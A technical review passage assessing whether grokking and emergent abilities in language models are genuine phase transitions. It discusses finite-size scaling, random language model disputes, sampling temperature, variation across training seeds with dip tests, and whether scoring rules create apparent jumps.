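Bi and colleagues applied these tests to grokking, the delayed generalisation that Power and colleagues found in modular arithmetic. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add numbers modulo a prime p. They used p, the order of the group, as the size variable, and the fraction f of the p² possible sums used in training as the setting.

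For the order parameter, they looked inside the network, which represents each sum as a list of 128 values. Across a held-out set of sums, these lists vary more in some directions than in others. Bi and colleagues ranked the directions by their share of the total variance and computed

m = ln(share of the top five directions / share of all the others).

If the top five carry half of the variance, m is 0, and if they carry 90 per cent, m is about 2.2. Earlier work had found that networks that grok modular arithmetic reorganise their representations into a few regular patterns, which should raise m. For each run, Bi and colleagues averaged m over the last 40 measurements, taken 25 steps apart. They were therefore testing for a transition as the amount of data changes, not during training, so a network could reach its final state gradually and still pass the test.

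The main sweep covered 13 primes, 10 training fractions and 50 seeds for each combination, or 6,500 runs for addition alone. A follow-up covered the region of the apparent transition in more detail, using six primes, of which only 307 and 397 were new.

| | Main sweep | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 13, from 53 to 251 | 6, from 149 to 397 |
| Training fractions | 10, from 0.15 to 0.80 | 11, from 0.36 to 0.46 |
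| Crossing of Binder curves | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC difference in favour of unlimited growth | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest Binder value, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

The rise in m became steeper as p increased, and the Binder curves crossed in a narrow range of training fractions, with no significant drift as p grew. To see whether fluctuations level off, Bi and colleagues fitted the peak susceptibility with both a power of p, which grows without limit, and a formula proportional to 1 − e^(−bp), which levels off. The power law was the better fit both times by the Akaike information criterion (AIC). Subtraction and multiplication gave similar results in the main sweep, with AIC differences of 9.2 and 8.7.

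Both formulas have two free parameters, so the AIC difference depends only on how well they fit. If each prime contributes one peak, a difference of 11.4 over 13 primes means the levelling-off formula left about 2.4 times as much squared error as the power law. A difference of 16.8 over six primes means it left about 16 times as much. The second result is much stronger, though it rests on six points.

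Whether the transition is first-order or continuous remains unresolved. At a first-order transition two phases coexist, like ice and water at the melting point. If m is zero in 90 per cent of measurements and +a or −a in the rest, U is 1 − 1/0.3, or about −2.3, so a deep negative minimum in U can indicate coexistence. In the main sweep the minimum extrapolated to about zero, which favoured a continuous transition, but in the follow-up it was negative at the two largest primes. Coexistence should also split the seeds into two groups, but Bi and colleagues found no such split.

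### Choices a critic would question

Using p as the size is reasonable in one respect, because increasing it enlarges the task while the network and its training procedure stay the same. Bi and colleagues argue that varying the number of parameters would instead compare different kinds of system. But increasing p also changes how many sums the network trains on and how often it repeats them. At a training fraction of 0.4, the network trains on about 1,100 sums when p is 53 and about 63,000 when p is 397. In 40,000 steps it goes through the smaller set more than 10,000 times and the larger one about 320 times. The sharpening could partly reflect these differences. The network also keeps its 128 dimensions, so for a large enough p it would presumably run out of capacity. Bi and colleagues acknowledge this, and it means that the trend they measured can't simply continue to the infinite limit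 on which the strict definition depends.

The usual cumulant values of 2/3 and 0 apply to an order parameter that is symmetric around zero, but Bi and colleagues describe theirs, m, as always positive. A positive quantity with little spread gives a cumulant near 2/3 on both sides of a transition. Bi and colleagues recognise that the usual values no longer apply, and rely on the argument that the cumulant curves should still meet at a true transition point. However, the cumulant measures distance from zero, and m is zero where the chosen number of leading directions carries half of the variance. Counting ten directions instead of five moves that point. In their checks, using three directions led to the same conclusion as using five, but using ten weakened it.

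A few unusual runs can also make the cumulant negative. If 48 of 50 seeds gave m = 1 and two gave m = 4, U would be about −0.46 even with no second phase. This is a good reason to leave the order of the transition open, as Bi and colleagues do.

They also had to decide which crossings to count, and kept only those on what they call the dominant branch. This gave 0.390 in the main sweep, compared with 0.411 in an earlier estimate from the same operation. The follow-up's 0.418 is close to the earlier figure, so the shift from 0.390 may be due more to the selection of crossings than to the size of the system.

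The comparison with a crossover is the weakest part of the argument, because Bi and colleagues tested only one crossover formula, 1 − e^(−bp), which rises in proportion to p at first and more slowly after that. If the measured peaks rose faster than p, the power law would fit better even if the peaks were about to level off just beyond p = 397. An S-shaped formula could describe a fast rise followed by a plateau. Bi and colleagues call their comparison a test against a simple alternative, "not an exhaustive census of every possible crossover ansatz". Their susceptibility also multiplies the variance by the number of seeds, which is always 50, instead of by the system size. This makes growth harder to find, because the variance itself has to increase. But m has no upper limit, so the variance could increase just because m takes larger values when p is large.

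The result is still the most direct evidence that grokking resembles a phase transition in the physicists' sense, because the curves sharpened and crossed, and either could have failed to happen. It holds for one small network, one family of tasks and a 7.5-fold range of sizes.

### Why a good S-curve is not enough

*Phase-Transitional Scaling*, from 2025, treats certain abilities of language models as phase transitions on different grounds. It fits an S-curve to each ability and takes the curve's midpoint as the ability's threshold and its steepness as the sharpness. Across 12 abilities, the S-curve fitted better in 47 of 48 comparisons. The complexity of the data accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the threshold, and training dynamics for 76 per cent of the variation in sharpness. Predictions for new data were four times as accurate as those from power laws.

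These results would be useful for forecasting, but they can't establish a phase transition. The independent switches follow an S-curve perfectly even though they have no transition. The relevant test is whether the sharpness keeps growing with system size, and an S-curve can fit excellently at every size whether or not it does.

*Phase-Transitional Scaling* also reports that curves from different architectures collapse onto a single curve, which explains 94 per cent of the variance. Physicists value such a collapse only if all sizes share one transition point f_c and one exponent ν, and the horizontal axis is (f − f_c) × size^(1/ν), so that size alone determines how far each curve is stretched. If each curve can have its own threshold and sharpness, any set of S-curves will collapse, including those of independent switches. Bi and colleagues attempted a collapse with a shared f_c and ν, but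 their estimates of 1/ν ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on which sizes they compared, and one version fitted so well that they suspected overfitting.

### The random language model

A dispute over the random language model, a much simpler system, shows how hard it can be to extrapolate. The model is a statistical model of grammars rather than a trained network, and DeGiuli (2018) introduced it in *Random Language Model* to study how a typical grammar behaves. Each grammar has N hidden symbols, comparable to "noun phrase" or "verb phrase", and a set of visible symbols, comparable to words. A rule replaces one hidden symbol with two others or with a visible one, and applying rules repeatedly produces a sentence. Each rule has a random weight e^X, where X is Gaussian with variance 1/(2ε). The parameter ε acts as a temperature. When it is high, all rules are about equally likely and the sentences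 look like noise, while at low ε a few rules dominate.

DeGiuli generated 120 grammars at each setting and 200 sentences from each grammar. Above a certain temperature, the entropy of the hidden symbols (a measure of their unpredictability) stayed near its maximum, log N. Below that temperature, the entropy dropped and an order parameter for patterns in rule use rose. DeGiuli called this a phase transition and suggested a parallel with children learning the grammar of their first language.

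Nakaishi and Hukushima (2021), in *Absence of Phase Transition in Random Language Model*, replied that there is only a crossover. They showed that DeGiuli's order parameter depends on the weights of the rules and on how often each hidden symbol occurs. In an endlessly branching sentence, a finite table of probabilities determines these frequencies. The frequencies vary smoothly with the weights, whose distribution varies smoothly with ε. The order parameter therefore has no jump or corner at any temperature above zero if the number of symbols is finite, even when the sentence is infinitely long.

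This left open what happens as N itself grows. Nakaishi and Hukushima computed Binder cumulants for 2 to 10 hidden symbols and found a dip that deepened as N increased, as it might near a phase transition. But the dip also moved towards zero temperature, so they saw no evidence of a transition at any positive temperature. In *Robustness of the Random Language Model* (2023), Lalegani and De Giuli still listed the existence of a true transition as an open question.

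*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (De Giuli, 2026), by the model's inventor, proposes a resolution, and *Phase structure of the Random Language Model* (Giorlandino, De Giuli and Goldt, 2026) later gives a shorter account. Both let N grow and the temperature fall together, keeping x = ε log N fixed. This combination comes from sums of rule weights. When a hidden symbol branches, it has N² possible pairs of successors, so the total weight is a sum of N² terms e^X. Write σ² for the variance of X. Values of X near σ² contribute most to the average of e^X, but the largest of N² samples is only about σ√(4 log N). If σ² is below this maximum, the sum contains many of the terms that contribute most and is close to its average. If σ² is above it, a typical sample lacks those terms, and the few largest weights dominate. The boundary is σ² = 4 log N, and since σ² = 1/(2ε), this gives x =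 1/8.

According to this theory, the entropy per symbol just above x = 1/8 is about (1 − 1/(8x)) log N, and below 1/8 it no longer grows with N. In the limit, the entropy as a share of its maximum therefore falls to zero at x = 1/8 and stays there, with a corner in the curve rather than a step. Giorlandino and colleagues also find two changes at higher temperatures. Symbols that share a parent become correlated at x = 1, and some symbols become more common than others at x = 1/2. This may be why earlier simulations gave different critical temperatures.

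On this account the change is smooth for any finite N, as Nakaishi and Hukushima had shown, and sharp only in the double limit. The critical temperature is 1/(8 log N), which is about 0.054 for 10 symbols and 0.034 for 40. Halving the value for 40 symbols would take 1,600 symbols. The critical temperature approaches zero as N grows, which is consistent with the drift of the Binder dip, although Nakaishi and Hukushima fitted that drift with a power of N instead of a logarithm. The theory depends on an approximation and is not a proof, but its predictions for energy, entropy and the use of rules match simulations fairly well.

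The dispute was largely about whether sentence length or the number of symbols should grow. An infinitely long sentence with a fixed set of symbols gives a crossover, while an infinite set of symbols with a falling temperature gives a transition. A modest range of sizes may also reveal little, since going from 10 to 40 symbols quadruples N but raises log N by only 60 per cent. If grokking depended on log p in a similar way, going from the prime 53 to 397 would raise it by only about 50 per cent.

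Nakaishi and Hukushima suggested looking for a transition in grammars whose rules depend on neighbouring symbols. *Statistical properties of probabilistic context-sensitive grammars* (2024) found a steeper change in such a model, but the Binder parameter still seemed to vary smoothly. The paper described a transition of the usual kind as unlikely but did not rule out one that other methods might detect.

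Toji, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions*, reached the opposite conclusion for a different grammar. They took sentence length as the size, varied it from 16 to 4,096 symbols, and found that the susceptibility grew with length around a temperature of 0.24. Below that temperature, correlations declined slowly with distance, as in a Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless transition, a continuous type known from thin magnetic films. Physicists don't expect a chain with only short-range interactions to have a transition. Toji and colleagues suggest that this one occurs because the sentence grows by inserting symbols, so two symbols that end up far apart may have started as neighbours. Their earlier model, in *Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless transition in a context-sensitive random language model* (2024), had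 included long-range interactions, which can cause a transition even in simple magnets. Such interactions can't explain the transition in the new model, though the evidence for it comes from simulations, without a proof.

### Temperature in real language models

Trained language models have a temperature too. The model gives each possible next token a score, and the sampling program chooses a token with probability proportional to e^(score/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 1, the program uses the probabilities the model learned. Low temperatures favour the most likely tokens and tend to produce repetitive text, while high temperatures produce nonsense.

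Nakaishi and colleagues looked for a phase transition between these regimes in GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. They labelled each word by its part of speech and took the length of the text, N, as the size. Their main measure was N times the variance of the share of proper nouns, which serves as a susceptibility. Below about T = 1, this measure kept growing with N, and above that it levelled off. In a later version of the paper, they report the same pattern in Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters and in models trained on five other languages. The pattern also appeared when they recorded only which characters were spaces, so it doesn't depend on the grammatical labels. In the 160-million-parameter model, it emerged after about 100 training steps.

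This is much better evidence than a steep curve at one length. Nakaishi and colleagues also propose that natural language sits at a critical point, based partly on their finding that real text is most probable under the final model at T = 1. But training fits the model's probabilities to real text at that temperature, so one would expect this result with or without a phase transition.

They also found that correlations between words at T = 1 decline as a power of distance, as they do in natural language and in magnets at the critical point. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) shows that such a power law can arise without a critical temperature. Kühn and Rosenow built an artificial language from a branching tree and computed the exact probability of every next token instead of training a model. In texts of 1,024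 tokens, a power law fitted better than an exponential decline at every temperature they tried, and its exponent changed smoothly with temperature.

This happens because each step along the tree's branches weakens a correlation by a constant factor, and doubling the distance between two words adds only about two steps. The correlation therefore falls by the same factor with each doubling, which is a power law. Kühn and Rosenow don't claim to rule out phase transitions in trained models. At high temperatures, little of their signal rose above the noise, and they did not test for growth with text length, which is Nakaishi and colleagues' main evidence.

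A peak at some temperature isn't conclusive either. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) measured how quickly a model's output changes with temperature and found peaks near 0.02 and 0.5. The peak near 0.5 also appeared in a basic model that picks each word by its overall frequency, regardless of the other words. This basic model is like the independent switches, so the paper suggests that "crossover" may be the better term for this peak.

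Other studies compare models with different numbers of parameters. *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 models of different sizes go from producing meaningful text to producing nonsense at the same temperature. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Criticality in Large Language Model Temperature Scaling*, found a sharp susceptibility peak in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They say the peak closely resembles a continuous transition but needs further investigation, because text generation is not an equilibrium system. A shared temperature shows that the change is robust, but it isn't a sign of a phase transition unless the change also sharpens with size, since a set of independent switches would also have the same midpoint at every size.

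Even growth with text length eventually stops in these models. At any temperature above zero, every token has some chance of coming next, and models such as GPT-2 take only a fixed number of previous tokens as input, so a long enough generated text would break out of any repetition. Correlations would then fade over very long distances, and the susceptibility would level off at low temperatures as well. This resembles Nakaishi and Hukushima's argument about grammars with a finite number of symbols. In the strict sense, the change near T = 1 can be a phase transition only if the number of tokens the model takes as input grows with the text.

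## Differences between training runs as the criterion

Finite-size scaling compares curves in which each point is usually a single training run or an average over several seeds. Both can mislead if runs with identical settings fall into two separate groups. Some researchers therefore argue for testing the distribution of outcomes over seeds instead of one curve. On this view, a claim about a model size covers all the models that the same training procedure could have produced at that size.

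### How a gradual change can look like a jump

Suppose every training run either succeeds and scores 0.9 or fails and scores 0.2. At one model size 30 per cent of runs succeed, and at the next size 60 per cent do. The mean score rises from 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41 to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. The median, which is the score of the middle run, rises from 0.2 to 0.9 because most runs now succeed. If a change must be at least 30 points (0.30) to count as sudden, only the change in the median qualifies.

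Testing more sizes in between would not remove the disagreement between the mean and the median. If the share of successes rose by one percentage point at a time, the mean would rise by 0.007 at each step, but the median would still jump by 0.7 when the share passed 50 per cent. The median therefore meets the 30-point rule however closely the sizes are spaced, even though the chance of success changes no faster there than anywhere else.

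A researcher who trains only one model at each size sees neither statistic. In this example, the larger model scores 0.7 higher 42 per cent of the time, they score the same 46 per cent of the time, and the larger model does worse 12 per cent of the time. Three careful researchers using the same training procedure could therefore report a breakthrough, a plateau and a decline respectively.

Averaging can also hide real jumps, as it may have done with Song and Cai's agents. If ten runs each jump from 0.2 to 0.9 at different points in training, their average rises in ten small steps of 0.07.

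### The dip test

A distribution with two peaks is called bimodal. *The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985) introduced the usual test for more than one peak. The test uses the distribution function, which gives the share of runs at or below each score. If the scores have a single peak, this function gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. If they form two clusters, it rises, levels off and rises again, which no single-peaked distribution can do. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the observed function and the single-peaked one that fits it best.

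For two very tight clusters, the dip is half the share of runs in the smaller cluster. The observed function makes two jumps, but a single-peaked function can make only one, at its peak. The closest single-peaked function matches the larger jump and passes through the middle of the smaller one, so it misses by half the smaller jump's height. A 30/70 split therefore gives a dip of 0.15, and an even split gives 0.25.

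The null hypothesis is that the scores have one peak. Hartigan and Hartigan estimated how large a dip chance alone produces by using samples from a uniform distribution, in which all scores in a range are equally likely. In large samples, this is the single-peaked distribution most easily mistaken for one with several peaks. Cheng and Hall (1998), in *Calibrating the excess mass and dip tests of modality*, point out that this choice makes the test very cautious. Bell-shaped data give smaller dips than uniform data, so the false alarm rate falls towards zero as the sample grows, whatever rate the researcher intended, and the test misses more real clusters. Cheng and Hall instead compare the data with a distribution whose peak is about as sharp as the one in the data. With bell-shaped data and an intended rate of 5 per cent, their method gave false alarms in 3.6 per cent of samples of 50 and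 4.8 per cent of samples of 200.

Freeman and Dale (2012), in *Assessing bimodality to detect the presence of a dual cognitive process*, measured how far apart two bell-shaped clusters must be for the standard test to find them. Two equal clusters had to be about three standard deviations apart. The distance rose to four when the smaller cluster held 25 per cent of the data, five at 10 per cent and seven at 5 per cent. These figures come from large samples of 250 to 2,000 observations. The test gave no false alarms but found only about six in ten of the two-cluster samples. Some of the misses were unavoidable, because equal clusters less than two standard deviations apart merge into one peak.

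Freeman and Dale also fitted models with one and two clusters and chose between them using the Akaike information criterion. This method found two clusters in 81 per cent of the samples that had only one. Many of these samples had a long tail on one side.

Few AI experiments have close to 250 runs. Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025), in *Z-Dip*, found that 50 observations were enough to detect a 70/30 split every time, but their clusters were eight standard deviations apart. They describe the dip statistic as unstable in very small samples. If one run in n succeeds and the rest fail with nearly the same score, the dip is 1/(2n), its smallest possible value, so a lone success never counts as evidence of a second cluster. If 10 per cent of runs succeed, there is a 35 per cent chance that a set of ten will include no successes.

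The observations must also be independent draws from the same distribution, as the R Documentation's *Hartigans' Dip Test for Unimodality* specifies. A hundred checkpoints from one run don't meet this requirement. They may well form two clusters if that run changed suddenly, but they don't show how runs with other seeds would have behaved.

### Hundreds of small models

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, ICML 2026) is the most thorough attempt to measure these distributions. The researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, training 200 models with different random seeds at each model size. They also trained models to count through sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60, using 250 seeds per size.

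In the addition task, every run failed at the smallest sizes. A cluster of successful runs appeared abruptly when the networks reached three layers or, in a separate series, two attention heads per layer. As the networks grew further, the share of runs above 20 per cent accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs both rose gradually. The most common outcome jumped from failure to success only at a larger size, and a researcher training one model per size would most likely have reported the breakthrough there.

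The sudden change could therefore be at the size where success first becomes possible or at the size where it becomes typical. Zhao and colleagues show that success can become typical through a gradual change in the odds. The change from impossible to possible still looks sudden in their data, and nobody can test a network between two and three layers because layers come in whole numbers. They tested eight depths and seven widths, so their claim that the odds change continuously means that the share of successful runs rose over several tested sizes instead of all at once.

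In the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose again as the networks became wider. Among runs with at least 50 per cent accuracy, the average kept improving, so the fall occurred because a smaller share of runs succeeded. A researcher who reported only the overall mean would conclude that some wider networks are worse at counting, when they were only less likely to learn to count.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the role of luck with two curves from the counting task, one with a dramatic jump and one close to a straight line. Each curve uses a single seed number at every network size, and the two are the most extreme of 250. The same seed number produces unrelated starting values in networks of different sizes, so the points on each curve are independent draws and don't show how one particular model would have grown.

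A third experiment tested grammar, with 80 seeds per configuration. The models turned statements such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary ("does") to the front, while a simpler, wrong rule moves the first auxiliary ("doesn't"). The training questions fitted both rules, but the test questions fitted only the correct one, so a model that follows either rule consistently scores 100 per cent or zero. Three-layer models clustered around 70 per cent. With six layers, most scored 100 per cent and some scored zero. The larger models thus each followed a rule more consistently but differed more from one another.

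Zhao and colleagues also varied the share of other training sentences that favour the correct rule. When that share reached 10 per cent, the mean score jumped from near zero to about 80 per cent. Since no run can score above 100 per cent, at least about 80 per cent of runs must have scored above zero. The odds of a run having some success therefore rose steeply, so a gradual change in those odds doesn't explain every jump.

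### Partly retrained language models

Pretraining a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took finished Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, and trained the whole network further. They trained on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For the smaller model, they repeated this with 80 sets of random values for each mixture.

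When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the training mixture, most of the smaller models scored near zero. At 10 per cent, they split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other 25 per cent or more. Above 20 per cent, all 80 runs scored around 25 per cent or better. The larger model consistently scored around 25 per cent or better when trained on the 10 per cent mixture.

All-or-nothing scoring can create two groups by itself, so Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss, which varies continuously with the probability the model gives to the right answer. The runs still fell into two clusters. For the smaller model on the 10 per cent mixture, the dip test gave p < 0.001 with 80 independent repetitions, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The distribution of loss on the training text had a single peak across the same kind of runs, so the clustering was specific to the task.

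Because guessing among four options gives 25 per cent, the main difference between the two groups is whether a model answers in the multiple-choice format at all. The original models could already do this, so the experiment measures how reliably they relearn a skill. All the runs also took their other layers from the same pretrained model. The experiment therefore did not test whether complete pretraining runs of a large model would split into two groups, or whether they would do so on abilities harder than following a format.

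### Chance and attention patterns

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the fifty complete PolyPythias pretraining runs, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Their four tasks included repeating a string, continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people a sentence refers to. Each task was a single prompt, and they counted a capability as present if the model's most likely next token was correct at the end of training. For each successful run, they then searched the checkpoints for the first correct answer.

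In the string-repetition task, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. The time of success varied widely between seeds but came earlier on average in larger models. This suggests that the two clusters arise partly from stopping all the runs at the same step. If each run learns a skill suddenly at a random time, some runs will have learned it by that step and others won't. Larger models tend to learn sooner, so more of them succeed before training ends.

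To find out what changed inside the models, Baherwani and colleagues compared the last checkpoint before success with the first one after it. They copied attention patterns, which record how much each token draws on each earlier token, from the later checkpoint into the earlier one. They did this one attention head at a time and ranked the heads by how much the copying raised the probability of the correct answer. Copying the patterns of the top 16 heads together, without changing anything else, recovered most of the later model's performance. This alone is not conclusive, because choosing heads by their effect on the same prompt biases the result upward.

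Artificial tasks gave a cleaner test, because the correct pattern was known in advance. In one, each output depended on eight of 16 input bits, and a small transformer made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When Baherwani and colleagues biased its attention towards the right bits, it learned the task in under 1,000. More attention heads also helped, perhaps because each head adds a separate chance of finding the pattern.

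Using a single prompt for each task is a weakness, because models began answering different prompts for the same task correctly at different training steps. Accuracy over a whole test set could therefore rise gradually even if each answer changed suddenly. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several string-repetition prompts on the 410-million-parameter models, only seven of the ten seeds succeeded on all of them, though all ten had passed the original. Scoring each run as right or wrong also divides the runs into two groups automatically, so the pass rates are not evidence of bimodality. Baherwani and colleagues add that their tasks are elementary and their models have under a billion parameters.

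Some sudden changes vary little between seeds. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) repeated six training configurations with three seeds each and found that, within each configuration, induction heads formed at nearly the same time for all three seeds. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that heads attending to the previous token tended to emerge around step 1,000 across Pythia seeds, though in different places in the network. Variation between seeds therefore can't be a necessary condition for a sudden change, although *The Viscosity of Logic* treats it as one. Such variation is more useful for explaining why single-run curves jump than for deciding whether a jump is real.

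### What the criterion would have to specify

The minimum number of runs for a criterion based on seeds depends on the claim. A researcher needs about 42 runs at each size to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a success rate of 30 per cent from one of 60 per cent, with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. Showing that the rate changed gradually between the two sizes would take a similar number of runs at each of several sizes in between.

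The researcher must also specify the summary statistic, since the mean, the median and the share of successful runs can lead to different conclusions about the same data. Using the share requires a definition of success and a rule for runs that crash. Zhao and colleagues defined success as 20 per cent accuracy for addition and 50 per cent for counting. In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026), six of eight runs learned to solve the harder problems, and the other two stalled and then crashed. The success rate is six out of eight if the crashed runs count as failures, and six out of six if they are excluded. The paper reports both counts, along with separate averages for all runs and for successful ones. Even with all eight runs included, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate is wide, from about 35 to 97 per cent.

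To claim that runs form two groups, researchers also need the criterion to include a test of the distribution's shape with known power, which is the chance of detecting two groups if they exist. They can estimate power beforehand by simulating clusters of the smallest size and separation that would matter. Without this step, they may rely on a dip test that has no power, as happened in one registered study, and such a test's failure to find two peaks is not evidence against two groups.

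Researchers should also simulate single-peaked data. Van Rooyen (2026), in *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests*, checked a statistical test that neuroscientists use to decide whether responses vary smoothly or fall into two states. The test, applied unchanged to simulated language-model data that varied smoothly, wrongly found two states in 989 of 12,000 datasets. The errors arose because the test assumed that every item has the same threshold. When thresholds differed, some items were already above theirs while others were still below, which looked like two states. Pooling runs with different training data or learning rates could create false clusters in the same way.

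### One run per model

This criterion is hard to apply to frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, because developers usually train each only once, and a single run can't show how much results vary between runs. Repeating the last stage of training with new seeds, as Zhao and colleagues did, is affordable, but it captures only the variation that arises in that stage. Researchers can train small models many times and might extrapolate their success rates to larger ones, but they can't check an extrapolated rate against one large run.

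The distribution across training runs matters when someone uses one model to draw conclusions about others, such as the next model of the same size or a larger one. In the lay summary of *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao and colleagues advise against trusting a single model as a guide to what its size makes possible. The distribution doesn't matter to a developer deciding whether to release a particular model, because the relevant evidence is how that model performs in tests.

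If a dangerous ability develops in 30 per cent of training runs at a given model size, a developer who trains one model has a 70 per cent chance of not finding it, and three models would all lack it about a third of the time. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one run in 20 develops the ability, the developer would need 59 runs without it. Training that many frontier models is not feasible, so a claim that an ability is absent at a given scale has to rest partly on evidence from smaller models or on an understanding of how the ability arises.

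## The case that the measurement creates the jump

The criteria so far, based on the size of a jump, growth with system size or differences between runs, all take the behaviour measure as given. Some sceptics argue that the measurement itself can create a sudden change. In one version, the model improves gradually, but the scoring rule makes the improvement look like a jump. In the other, the jump comes from the probe, the procedure a researcher uses to examine the model.

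### All-or-nothing scores

Suppose the correct answer to a question is ten tokens long, and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the expected score is p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
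| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Between the last two rows, accuracy per token improves by 4 points, but the score improves by just over 30, enough to count as a sudden change under AllocBench's rule. The score also depends on the length of the answer, which can confound comparisons between models, including comparisons of misaligned behaviour. Longer tasks exaggerate small differences even more. An agent that must get 40 steps in a row right succeeds 67 per cent of the time if each step succeeds with probability 0.99, but only 13 per cent of the time if that probability is 0.95. Compounding errors may therefore explain part of the drop in success that Song and Cai found in their agents.

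Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They were replying to Wei and colleagues, who had defined emergent abilities as those that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. According to Berti and colleagues, Schaeffer's team rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by token edit distance, the number of token changes needed to correct an answer, and reported smooth improvement instead of jumps. They also produced artificial jumps in image-processing networks through their choice of measure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives much the same account, contrasting sharp jumps in accuracy with a smooth trend in the probability of each token.

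Berti and colleagues cite scores on three-digit addition of 1, 8 and 80 per cent for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. If a model's loss on a token is ℓ, it gives the right token a probability of e^(−ℓ), so its chance of getting a whole answer right is e^(−total loss). If all the addition problems are equally hard, the total loss is 4.61 for the smallest model and 2.53 for the middle one. If loss keeps falling as the same power of model size, it reaches 0.34 at 175 billion parameters, which gives a score of 72 per cent. Smooth progress could therefore explain most of the leap from 8 to 80 per cent. The estimate is fragile, though, because it would have been 56 per cent if the smallest model had scored 2 per cent instead of 1.

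Small tests make the problem worse. A model that gets each token right half the time will get a whole ten-token answer right about once in a thousand attempts, so it would score zero on a 100-question test about 91 per cent of the time. A researcher might conclude that the model lacked the ability. Schaeffer's team generated more test questions and found that the smaller GPT-3 models did perform above chance on arithmetic.

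### Replies to the sceptics

The ten-token calculation assumes that errors are independent. If a model got every token right in 80 per cent of its answers and every token wrong in the rest, its accuracy per token and its score would both be 0.80, so the scoring rule would not exaggerate anything. The amount of exaggeration therefore has to be measured for each task.

Berti and colleagues also question the use of edit distance. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. If each digit is a token, an answer of 2724 has only one wrong token, but it is off by 7,000. Edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic skill, although the sceptics need it only to detect gradual progress. A bigger problem is that edit distance can improve for reasons unrelated to addition, for example when the model learns how many digits to write. Berti and colleagues add that Schaeffer's team plotted accuracy on a logarithmic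 scale in one comparison, which can make a climb from below 10 per cent to nearly 100 look smooth.

Communications of the ACM reports that 25 of the 29 measures Schaeffer's team examined showed no emergence. That count depends on a strict threshold. Berti and colleagues write that a result counted as emergent only if the range of scores across models was more than 100 times the median difference between successive scores. Five models scoring 24, 25, 26, 27 and 97 per cent would have a ratio of 73 and would not qualify, despite the final jump of 70 points.

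Some sudden changes also appear under measures that give partial credit. Wei and colleagues found them in modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, among other tasks. Berti and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Gu and colleagues, in which models learned facts from synthetic biographies mixed into web text. Even validation loss, which is continuous, showed sharp transitions both as the models grew and as the share of biographies rose. The two clusters of training runs that Zhao and colleagues found were also visible in a continuous loss.

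Another reply is that the arithmetic is right but matters less for tasks that are valuable only when completed in full. A program that fails to run is of little use even if 99 per cent of its tokens are right, and a cyberattack that fails at its last step may do no damage. For these tasks, the all-or-nothing score measures what matters, and a steep rise in it is a real change in what the model can do. A continuous measure may still give earlier warning, but only if someone knows which measure to watch. The computer scientist Tianshi Li told Quanta Magazine (2024) that Schaeffer's team had not explained how to predict which measures would show abrupt improvement, or when, so the abilities remained unpredictable in that sense.

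### Thresholds in pretraining loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, ordered models by pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token, instead of by size. In their main experiment, they trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested checkpoints saved during training. On 12 tests, checkpoints with the same loss scored about the same, whatever the model size. Scores on eight tests improved from the start, but on the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematical word problems in both languages, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb.

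For the two sets of exam questions, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with two continuous measures, the probability that the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others) for each question, then averages these totals over all questions, so a lower score is better. Both measures showed a threshold at about the same loss as accuracy did.

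The Brier score also improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues show that this is not evidence of gradual progress, because the score can improve without a model learning anything about the questions. A model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 0 on the quarter of questions where A is correct and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. A model that always gives each of the four options 25 per cent gets a better score of 0.75.

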